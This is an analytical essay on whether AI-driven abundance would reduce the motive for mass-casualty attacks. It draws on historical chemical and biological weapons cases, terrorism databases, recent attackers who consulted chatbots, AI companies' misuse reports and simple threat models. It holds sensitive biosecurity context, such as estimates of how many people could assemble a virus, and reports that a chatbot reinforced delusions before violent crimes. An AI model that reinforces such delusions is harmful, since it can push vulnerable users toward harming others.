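The Islamic State was far richer, with an income in 2014 that researchers at King's College London put at between $1 billion and $1.9 billion. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It wanted to establish and expand a religious state, and used chemical weapons mostly in battle. Its fighters set off crude chlorine devices dozens of times and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had used chlorine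 bombs in 2006 and 2007. A CIA officer who worked against that network told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not.

Money was not the Islamic State's main constraint. The United States and its allies bombed its workshops and killed or captured some of its specialists, and then the group lost its territory.

The best evidence in these cases that abundance could help comes from one of those specialists, Suleiman al-Afari, who was a geologist at an Iraqi ministry in Mosul when the Islamic State captured the city in 2014. He told Joby Warrick of *The Washington Post* that he agreed to help make chemical weapons because the group had become the government and he wanted to keep being paid. Someone who could live well without a salary would find it easier to turn down such work, and a group that can't hire specialists may have to do without their skills. But refusing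 the Islamic State was dangerous at any income, and Afari was a prisoner facing execution when he told Warrick this, so he had a strong reason to present himself as an employee rather than a believer.

### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone in sending them. He had a doctorate in microbiology and worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

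If the FBI is right, Ivins had the kind of life that Amodei expects to restrain a capable biologist. The Justice Department's summary suggests that he feared the government would end the vaccine research he had spent his career on, and hoped an attack would revive interest in it. It also describes a long history of mental illness. A higher income would not have solved either problem. More funding for his research might have calmed him, but laboratories would still compete for attention and prestige even if goods were cheap.

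His ability to carry out the attack depended little on personal wealth, since his employer provided the laboratory. The harm stayed limited because he sent only a few letters and anthrax rarely spreads between people. Some of the letters told recipients to take penicillin, a warning that someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to give.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, before resigning in 1969. From 1971 he lived in a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. One bomb, on an airliner in 1979, might have killed everyone on board if it had worked as intended.

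Ted Kaczynski was poor by choice, having given up a professor's salary. In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which *The Washington Post* printed in 1995, he argued that people need goals that require serious effort. He thought modern society harmed them by supplying necessities too easily and leaving them with artificial goals. A world in which machines met every material need is close to what he was trying to prevent, so abundance would probably have strengthened his stated motive.

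His journals give a more personal motive. In 1971 he wrote that he wanted revenge, and he did not claim to be acting for the good of humanity. In 1998 a psychiatrist who examined him for the court provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected. If it was correct, better treatment might have helped, but he would have had to accept that treatment, and he distrusted psychiatry.

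A few thousand dollars from his brother David may have helped Kaczynski to kill. David sent the money around the time of the last two murders and later feared that it had paid for them. Kaczynski mostly attacked chosen individuals with handmade bombs, and his expertise was in mathematics, so his intelligence did not give him the means to kill thousands.

### The effect of more wealth in each case

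Nobody can know how these people would have behaved with more money, so the answers in the table are judgements. The last column gives the main evidence for each judgement.

| Case | Would more wealth have removed the motive? | Would more wealth have supplied more means? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Probably not among the leaders; perhaps for some recruits | Little, because it already had more than it could use well | Strong on means, from interviews with members; weaker on Asahara's motive |
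| Rajneeshees | No, because they wanted political control | No, because the attack was cheap | Fairly strong, since the plotters' aim came out in court cases |
| Al-Qaeda | No for bin Laden, who was already rich | Somewhat, if it could also have found specialists | Strong on bin Laden's wealth; the effect of a larger budget is a guess |
| Islamic State | No for the leaders; possibly for specialists working for pay | Somewhat, though air strikes were a greater obstacle | One prisoner's account of his motive; good evidence that the group was rich |
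| Bruce Ivins | Probably not | No, because his employer provided the laboratory | Weak, since no court tested the case and his motive is disputed |
| Theodore Kaczynski | No, and abundance might have strengthened it | Somewhat, by paying for travel and materials | His own writings, which give conflicting motives |

These answers are mostly about giving the same people more money. Abundance for everyone would also change the society around them, including how many followers a man like Asahara could attract, and the cases provide much less evidence about that.

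### Plots since 1990

Binder and Ackerman (2021) point out in *Pick Your POICN* that most research on terrorism with unconventional weapons relies on theory or a few prominent cases. To help fill this gap, they and their colleagues at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built a database of plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A recent version, described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), contains 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks and the rest were plots that never got that far.

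| Motive or ideology | All events | Attacks and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnic nationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Other | 36 | 22 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |

The famous cases are not typical. Cults account for only 7 percent of these events, and few of the attackers had scientists or money like Aum's. Binder concludes that the attackers generally lacked significant skill or experience with chemical or biological materials. Their weapons are known to have killed 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack. An earlier version of the database, covering 1990 to 2020, listed 980 deaths, so neither total is exact. On either count, unconventional weapons have killed far fewer people than guns and bombs.

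At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and poor countries have more civil wars, so growth that prevented those wars would probably prevent many chemical attacks. This supports the optimists, but insurgents have shown very little interest in biological weapons, which Amodei considers the most likely route to a catastrophe.

The number of events has also fallen since about 2000, but global economic growth is an unlikely explanation because attacks rose and fell with the activity of particular groups. They peaked with Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler tested national wealth more directly in 2007 and found that income per person did not explain the use of unconventional weapons by nationalists, religious fundamentalists or cults.

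### Education, work and personal grudges

A second START database covers 541 individuals who used or tried to use such weapons between 1932 and 2024. Binder could establish the education of only 148 of them. Of those, 105, or 71 percent, had at least some higher education, including 54 with some postgraduate education. The true share could be anywhere from 19 percent, if none of the other 393 had been to university, to 92 percent, if all of them had. Journalists are also more likely to mention an attacker's doctorate than his lack of one. So the figures don't establish that these attackers were unusually well educated, though advanced training does seem to be more common among them than among ordinary terrorist recruits.

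Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared people in the United States who sought chemical or biological weapons with other violent extremists. Maryland Today reports that they found no evidence that education made a difference. Extremists who were older, jobless or students were more likely to seek these weapons, as were those devoted to a single issue. Jobless people and students may have more free time for a long project, or less to lose, and a society with little paid work would have more people in that position. But the study was exploratory and compared extremists only with one another, so it can't show whether unemployment made anyone an extremist.

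The deadliest individuals did not kill for ideological reasons. Twelve people in START's database each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and Binder classifies all twelve as criminals. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014) explain that the separate database of events excludes those with criminal or personal motives, so a researcher who used only that database would miss most of these killings.

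Money and work matter more in criminal cases, which START has begun to collect separately. The collection has 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths. In many of them the attacker harmed the public to punish an employer or a business rival. In 2002, for example, Chen Zhengping poisoned food from a competitor's snack shop near Nanjing in China, reportedly out of jealousy at its success, and killed about 40 people. If he had not depended on his own shop for a living, he might have had less reason to hate a rival, though abundance would not have stopped him envying a more successful man. Prosperity might reduce killings like this more than any others in the record. They are still far smaller than the catastrophes that worry Amodei, and Binder notes that attackers often did not intend to harm so many people.

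### People missing from the record

These records can't include people who wanted to kill on a mass scale but never found a way to begin. In START's data, attackers are known to have abandoned 32 plots involving unconventional weapons, and in 12 of those cases they then planned an attack with conventional weapons. Binder suspects that other bombers and gunmen also considered chemical or biological weapons first, but that nobody found out.

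The famous cases leave out people who wanted to attack but never got far enough to be noticed, and this affects what we can learn from those cases about wealth. Successful attackers tend to be more capable than others who want to attack, and they may also be richer. Aum could try to make biological weapons because it had scientists and laboratories, whereas a poor, isolated man with the same wish might have left no trace. Hardship may drive many of these unseen people, and abundance might change their minds, but it might instead give them the means they lacked.

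The six cases would be too few to settle the question even if they were a random sample. If more wealth would not have removed the motive in any of them, it could still plausibly do so in as many as 39 percent of such cases, because at that rate a random sample of six would have a 5 percent chance of including none where it would.

The next attackers may also differ from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to wealth or technology. Amodei observes that murderers copy one another. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new invention explains the change. Very few people have copied biological attacks so far, perhaps because none of these attacks has killed as many people as imitators would want to kill.

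## Observations since AI spread: attackers who use it and attackers who target it

The best-documented attempts at mass killing took place before people could ask a chatbot for technical advice. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, investigators have found that several violent attackers used such tools, and a few people have turned to violence because of AI itself. These cases are recent, and courts have not yet judged some of them. But they are the most direct evidence so far about who wants to use AI to kill, and about whether the transition to abundance gives people new reasons for violence.

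### Attackers who used chatbots

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. In recordings and writings they attributed to him, he argued that it is wrong to bring people into the world because nobody can consent to being born. He called himself a "pro-mortalist", someone who thinks death is better than life.

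Of the recent attackers, Bartkus comes closest to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because he objected to human life in general. A higher income would not have removed that objection. But people with such views often base them on how much suffering life contains, so a world with less disease and hardship might produce fewer of them. His writings also reportedly mentioned the recent death of a close friend, a loss that abundance could not have made up for.

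Matthew Livelsberger had a secure career in the US Army's Special Forces. On 1 January 2025 he shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, leaving seven people with minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information while preparing. In notes he left behind, he called the explosion a wake-up call to a country he thought was collapsing, and said he needed to clear his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. The FBI considered it the suicide of a veteran struggling with post-traumatic stress. He was not short of money in any ordinary sense, though abundance might have helped him by paying for better treatment.

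Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly sent a newspaper a manifesto he had written with ChatGPT's help, then stabbed three girls at his school. All three survived. His choice of victims suggests, but doesn't prove, hostility to girls. Finland has free schools, public health care and a generous welfare state, so he grew up with more material security than most people in history.

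It is harder to tell what part ChatGPT played in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned.

Members of organized groups use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Indian charges over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The main suspect, whom investigators link to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, allegedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive devices. Several of the suspects were doctors, so the case resembles the older records of educated militants.

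Poverty is more likely to have mattered in north-eastern Nigeria, a very poor region where the jihadist group Boko Haram operates. In a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had trained some of them in person. Growth that brought jobs and a functioning state might well have kept some of these men out of the group, but the study covers how they used AI, so it can't show how many joined for economic reasons. None of the AI use Juelich described involved weapons of mass destruction.

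An attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot made much difference. By 2026, 31 percent of Americans told pollsters that they interacted with AI at least several times a day, so police would find chatbot records on many attackers' phones even if AI had no effect on violence. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but they expect many to still fail because of inexperience, stress and poor organization. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

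For understanding motive, the attackers' circumstances matter more than the quality of the advice they received. The lone attackers lived in rich countries, and their known reasons had more to do with death, war, politics or other people than with money. But there are only a handful of these cases, and like the older ones, they leave out people who considered an attack and decided against it.

### Misuse for money and misuse for a cause

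AI companies see far more misuse than the news reports, and they publish accounts of some of it. Most of the published cases involve money or the interests of a government. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and emergency services, then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Another criminal with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities, earning money for their government.

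OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began public reporting in February 2024. The abuses it listed were scams, hacking, covert propaganda and attempts by authoritarian governments to monitor people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them.

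People who want to kill for an ideology or a private obsession rarely appear in these reports. They are probably rare, but companies would also find them harder to notice than fraudsters, who need many messages and many victims. One person planning an attack may ask only a few questions that resemble a student's. A company that finds such a person may tell the police and publish nothing. Companies also can't see what people do with downloaded models. In May 2026, the website Hugging Face alone offered 368,944 models that generate text.

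Abundance should reduce misuse for profit, the kind companies see most often, more than it reduces other misuse, although the lottery studies suggest that extra money may change offenders less than one would expect. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will help terrorist groups raise money mainly through fraud, so fewer fraudsters could also mean fewer people with skills those groups can use.

A fall in total misuse could hide a lack of progress on the most dangerous kind. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in a year, 900 of them for fraud, 90 for work on behalf of governments and 10 for planning violence. If rising prosperity then removes two thirds of the fraudsters, the total falls by 60 percent to 400, but the number of people planning violence stays the same.

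American officials say the North Korean government uses such earnings to pay for its weapons programmes. Abundance might persuade individual workers to stop, if their government let them, but a government with plenty of money could build weapons without their wages.

### Grievances on the road to abundance

Most research on AI and terrorism concerns how violent people use the technology. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, *CTC Sentinel*, the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage examines how AI might make people violent, including people who never use it.

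Veilleux-Lepage sorts the likely grievances about AI into economic, institutional and personal ones. Economic grievances arise when some people lose work or pay more for electricity while a few companies collect the profits. Institutional grievances concern governments that fail to control AI, or that use it to watch people or choose whom to kill. He also counts the fear that AI will destroy civilization as institutional, because people who hold it may decide that no government will act in time. Personal grievances include loneliness, the loss of a skilled worker's identity and direct injury, for example when someone believes that a chatbot drove a relative to suicide.

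A problem Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap connects all of these. Suppose software rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits. Engineers who had never heard of him designed it, an official bought it and a clerk passed on the result. The decision harms him, but no single person chose to harm him. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people in his position may turn their anger on a visible target, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a data centre. He thinks the danger is greater because AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, which leaves people feeling that peaceful complaint is useless.

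This argument is weakest where it moves from an invisible culprit to a visible one. Veilleux-Lepage himself cites research showing that people mobilize more readily when they can name who is responsible, so a technology that hides responsibility might leave many of them resigned.

Veilleux-Lepage also answers the objection that grievances about AI seem too common to explain such rare violence. Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI or have lost something to it, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on such a grievance. He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. In a few people, it combines with other factors researchers already know about, such as isolation, a violent ideology and the belief that nothing else will work.

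That reply meets the objection, but it means the theory predicts little about how many attackers AI will create. If other factors decide which few people act, doubling the number of aggrieved people need not double the number of attacks. AI might also redirect violence without adding to it. Veilleux-Lepage accepts that AI can create a grievance, intensify an existing one or just give it a target. A man who attacks a data centre because it has become the obvious target might otherwise have attacked a bank. As he makes clear, Veilleux-Lepage's article proposes categories but does not test them on data.

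Some of these grievances would fade if abundance arrived safely, and others could last. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

| Grievance | Likely effect of secure, widely shared abundance |
|---|---|
| Lost income | Mostly disappears |
| Wealth and control in few hands | Continues if ownership stays concentrated, though fewer people go without |
| Data centres' use of local power and water | Eases if energy becomes very cheap |
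| Surveillance and AI weapons | Continues, because rich governments can use both |
| Fear of extinction | Eases if people come to trust the systems |
| Lost skill, status and company | Uncertain, and worse if nothing replaces work |
| Injury blamed on an AI system | Continues while such injuries happen |

Even real improvements in living standards may not ease a grievance that rests on a false belief. In 2020, people who thought 5G phone networks were spreading COVID-19 helped to destroy about 90 phone masts in the United Kingdom. The masts had not harmed them, so better living standards would not have removed the supposed harm.

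AI could also create a motive by talking to people. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that a chatbot can act as a mentor, confirming a lonely person's grievances and encouraging commitment. In Kruglanski's theory, would-be extremists need other people to accept their story, and a chatbot might partly fill that role. Veilleux-Lepage cites a *New York Times* investigation in which reporters interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, over 30 of whom reported crises linked to chatbots. One psychiatrist had evaluated two people in violent felony cases whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced before the crimes. These are clinicians' reports without a comparison group, so they can't show how often chatbots make people violent or calm them down.

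### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing AI company heads and investors, and listed names and addresses.

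The case against him cites fear of extinction, not poverty. The federal complaint quotes his writing on "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that he had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college, so he probably wasn't well off. But the U.S. Attorney's Office mentions no complaint about money in its account of his document.

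Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges (AP, 2026). His lawyer cited an "acute mental health crisis" and a history of autism and mental illness (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). But the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental health problems and that Moreno-Gama had understood what he believed his mission to be.

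At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but was not seeking that option for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. Police had also been trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel and might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). As of the July hearing, the allegations had not been tested at trial, and he is presumed innocent.

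If the prosecutors are right about his motive, the promise of abundance would have done little to deter him, because someone who expects humanity to die soon thinks he has little future to lose. Earlier treatment might have prevented the attack if his lawyer is right about psychosis, and a richer society could afford more such treatment.

His alleged aim was also apparently to prevent mass death rather than cause it, so he is a poor example of the people who worry Amodei. But someone who believes that a few killings would save everybody could justify many more in the same way. Kaczynski's revolt against technology might have led him to do so if he had had the means.

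Fear of AI comes partly from people inside the industry. Heads of AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic while telling the public that it is coming anyway. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. If it is right, giving people a real say over AI might calm them more than forecasts of abundance would.

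### Data centres and a warehouse fire

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, a gunman fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis. Nobody was hurt. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". He had supported a data centre in his district. Good Morning America (2026) reports that a city commission approved it on 1 April. According to CBS News, police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect at the time. The note is therefore the main evidence of motive.

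Opposition to data centres is partly about money. Data centres draw power from the shared grid, which raises electricity bills, and some use a great deal of water. Abundant clean energy would remove much of this complaint. But companies need the data centres to develop the AI that is supposed to produce the abundance, so residents face higher bills and heavy water use before any benefits. Gurr's theory would predict anger then, even if everyone later became rich.

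Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that the shooting was the first violence in a widespread local campaign and that Gibson did not change his position. A neighbourhood group formed to oppose the project condemned the attack in a statement to Mirror Indy (2026). Other opponents turned to elections. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that a coalition of Black churches warned Gibson and others to expect opposition at the polls. This is consistent with Veilleux-Lepage's view that grievances are less dangerous while people have peaceful ways to pursue them.

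Hostility spread during the year. By September, residents elsewhere in the United States had been arrested at public meetings and local officials had received threats (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). The same month, Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, described vandals who left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. These incidents involve intimidation and property damage, which are far less serious than attempts to kill thousands, but they show that some people will break the law over AI.

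The best evidence that abundance would reduce misuse comes from a fire not directly related to AI. Federal prosecutors allege that in April 2026 Chamel Abdulkarim burned down the distribution centre where he worked in Ontario, California, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. He allegedly texted a colleague that "all you had to do was pay us enough to live". If that was his motive, better pay might have prevented the fire.

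Abdulkarim also allegedly compared his act to the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurer, and said that many people would understand. About a week after Thompson's death, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 told pollsters the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. Abundance would give an attacker money but not the admiration he may also want if he expects that kind of approval.

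### Machine-breaking in England

Workers have attacked new technology before. In 1811 English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing the knitting frames that threatened their trade, destroying nearly 1,000 in the first three months. Historians have better data on the Swing riots, which began in 1830, when farm labourers attacked threshing machines. The machines had taken away an important source of winter work, beating grain from the stalks by hand.

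The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2020 that parishes with more threshing machines had more riots. Farmers might have bought the machines in places where they already got on badly with their workers, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, which the machines threshed well, and it predates the machines. Parishes with such soil also had more unrest, which suggests that the machines caused riots, unless heavy soil did so in some other way.

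The effect was weaker where labourers could find other jobs and stronger where landowners had fenced off common land and left workers poorer. Both results support the idea that prosperity prevents violence, provided it comes with work. They also suggest that AI will cause less unrest if the people it displaces can find other jobs.

But the rioters wanted to keep their wages, and they are not known to have killed anyone. Breaking machines also had a practical purpose, and Veilleux-Lepage cites later research that found it delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties. A mass poisoning would not bring back anyone's job. Job losses from AI could therefore cause much sabotage without adding many people who want a catastrophe.

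### Loss of status

Displaced workers may lose standing as well as wages. In a 2017 article, the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall used surveys from 20 rich democracies in which people placed themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. Those who put themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a university degree had slipped down the ladder relative to other people since 1987, while most of the countries grew much richer.

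This supports Hirsch's argument that growth can't give everyone a high rank. It is weaker evidence about violence, because voting for a populist party is legal and peaceful, and nearly everyone who feels looked down on does nothing more extreme. The survey correlations also don't prove that low status changed anyone's vote, since people drawn to these parties may be more inclined to see themselves as ignored.

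AI could also lower the status of people with advanced training, whom earlier waves of automation mostly spared. If AI made a microbiologist's expertise worthless, he would lose the career that Amodei expects to restrain him, but he would keep his knowledge and perhaps his access to a laboratory.

Veilleux-Lepage raises the related possibility that AI researchers who come to believe they have built something disastrous might sabotage it, though he knows of no researcher who has planned or committed such violence. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so if one did, a shortage of money would be an unlikely explanation.

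### Young people looking for work

So far, AI may have hurt people starting their careers the most, but the evidence is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

The Banque de France, France's central bank, found a milder pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the total number of people working in the exposed occupations had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes, such as a weak economy.

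These findings can all be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they lay anyone off, and may do so earlier in some countries than in others. A graduate who never gets a first job isn't counted as a layoff, but resembles the educated people without suitable work who were most sympathetic to terrorism in the Gallup surveys.

Even if unemployment causes violence, job losses from AI could increase it only modestly. Suppose 10 percent of young adults are out of work, and they are twice as likely as the others to become violent. If AI raises unemployment to 15 percent, violence among young adults rises by about 5 percent. If the unemployed are four times as likely to become violent, it rises by about 12 percent. These figures assume that AI affects only people who lose or never find a job. Fear of losing their jobs could also make some people still at work more violent,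 but nobody has yet measured this effect.

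## Threat models: how much a smaller pool of willing attackers would lower the risk

Abundance may make some people less willing to attack, and the upheaval on the way to it may make others more willing. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many of these people could carry out an attack, how often attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. A threat model combines these factors in a structured account of who might attack, why, how, and how likely they are to succeed.

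### Ability multiplied by motive

The expected number of attempts in a year is the number of people able to attack, multiplied by the share of them who would try that year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used a version of this formula to estimate how long a civilization could last once many of its members were able to destroy it.

In the example below, AI makes a hundred times as many people able to attack, while abundance halves the share who would try.

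| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Share who would try in a given year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.03 | 1.5 |

Attempts rise fiftyfold, from about one every 33 years to three every two years, even though the share of people willing to attack has halved. Abundance would have to reduce that share to one in 100 million to bring attempts back to their old level.

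Of these figures, only the 30,000 has a source. The biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. He started from the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates awarded by American universities in 20 years. He then assumed that at least three times as many scientists in related fields had the same skills, and that the United States trains about a third of such people. He added that these people could not yet start a new pandemic, because nobody had publicly identified a virus likely to cause one.

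Estimates of how many people have the ability vary widely. In testimony to the US Congress a year earlier, Esvelt (2021) put the figure at over 5,000. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, though he thought far fewer were engineering organisms. If one in a million of them tried each year, these counts would imply between 0.005 and 0.18 attempts a year. That 36-fold range comes only from uncertainty about ability, and it is much larger than the twofold effect of halving the share of capable people who would try.

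The figure of 3 million is invented but not unreasonably high. Amodei believes that AI models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, produce a biological weapon. Far more than 3 million people have such degrees. The example also assumes that the newly able people are no more inclined to attack than the experts were. If Amodei is right that experts are less inclined to kill than most people, attempts would rise more than fiftyfold.

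### From attempts to catastrophes

Most attempts would fail, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack gets through every stage, and then by the expected number of casualties. It sets no value for the number of biological attacks, so it can't show how much a change in motive would matter. But it explains why greater knowledge may not make attacks much more likely to succeed. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the hardest one limits the chance of success, and for biological weapons the hardest stages are physical.

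Suppose an attack has two stages that depend on knowledge, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and a physical stage with a 1 percent chance. The whole attack then has a 0.04 percent chance of success. If AI raises the chance at both knowledge stages to 80 percent, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, but only to 0.64 percent, and even perfect knowledge could not raise it above 1 percent.

With this chance of success, the 1.5 attempts a year in the earlier example would produce about one successful attack a century. That is still 800 times the rate before AI, because attempts have increased fiftyfold and the success rate sixteenfold. Halving motive reduces the number of attempts but not the success rate, which AI also raises.

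Forecasters don't expect risk to rise in proportion to skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a large human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful at laboratory tasks. So the hundredfold rise in ability in the example doesn't imply a hundredfold rise in danger.

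*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares nine cyberattack scenarios and tentatively finds that AI raises the total risk in seven. Its models include the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. None of these factors accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios. Fewer attackers would lower the risk but leave the other three factors unchanged.

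### Motive in AI companies' threat models

AI companies' threat models mostly leave out motive. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Most concern skill or resources, such as Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors". The AI company Magic is unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attackers.

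Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. Abundance could increase at least the last three. A company that used this list and expected abundance would have to assume more capable attackers, but because the list omits motive, it wouldn't account for any fall in the number of people willing to attack.

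Esvelt sorts potential attackers by motive. He thinks governments want knowledge or a deterrent, and that fear of retaliation or punishment can restrain them. Extremists want to force others to meet their demands, and threats can partly restrain them. Zealots want mass death and can't be deterred. He estimates that there are more than 1,000 extremists and more than 1,000 zealots, though most zealots lack the skills for original research. If abundance works mainly by giving people more to lose, it should restrain governments and some extremists but have almost no effect on zealots.

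### When successful attacks are rare

Let *λ* (lambda) be the expected number of *successful* attacks in a year. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*λ*)

Halving motive halves *λ*, but the effect on *P* depends on how large *λ* was to begin with.

| Expected successful attacks a year (*λ*) | Chance of at least one | Chance after motive halves | Reduction in risk |
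|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 22.1% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 77.7% | 52.8% | 32% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |

Halving the number of willing attackers nearly halves the risk of a successful attack when such attacks are rare, but if several are expected each year, at least one remains almost certain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to cause one, which is a good approximation only when the expected number of successful attacks is small.

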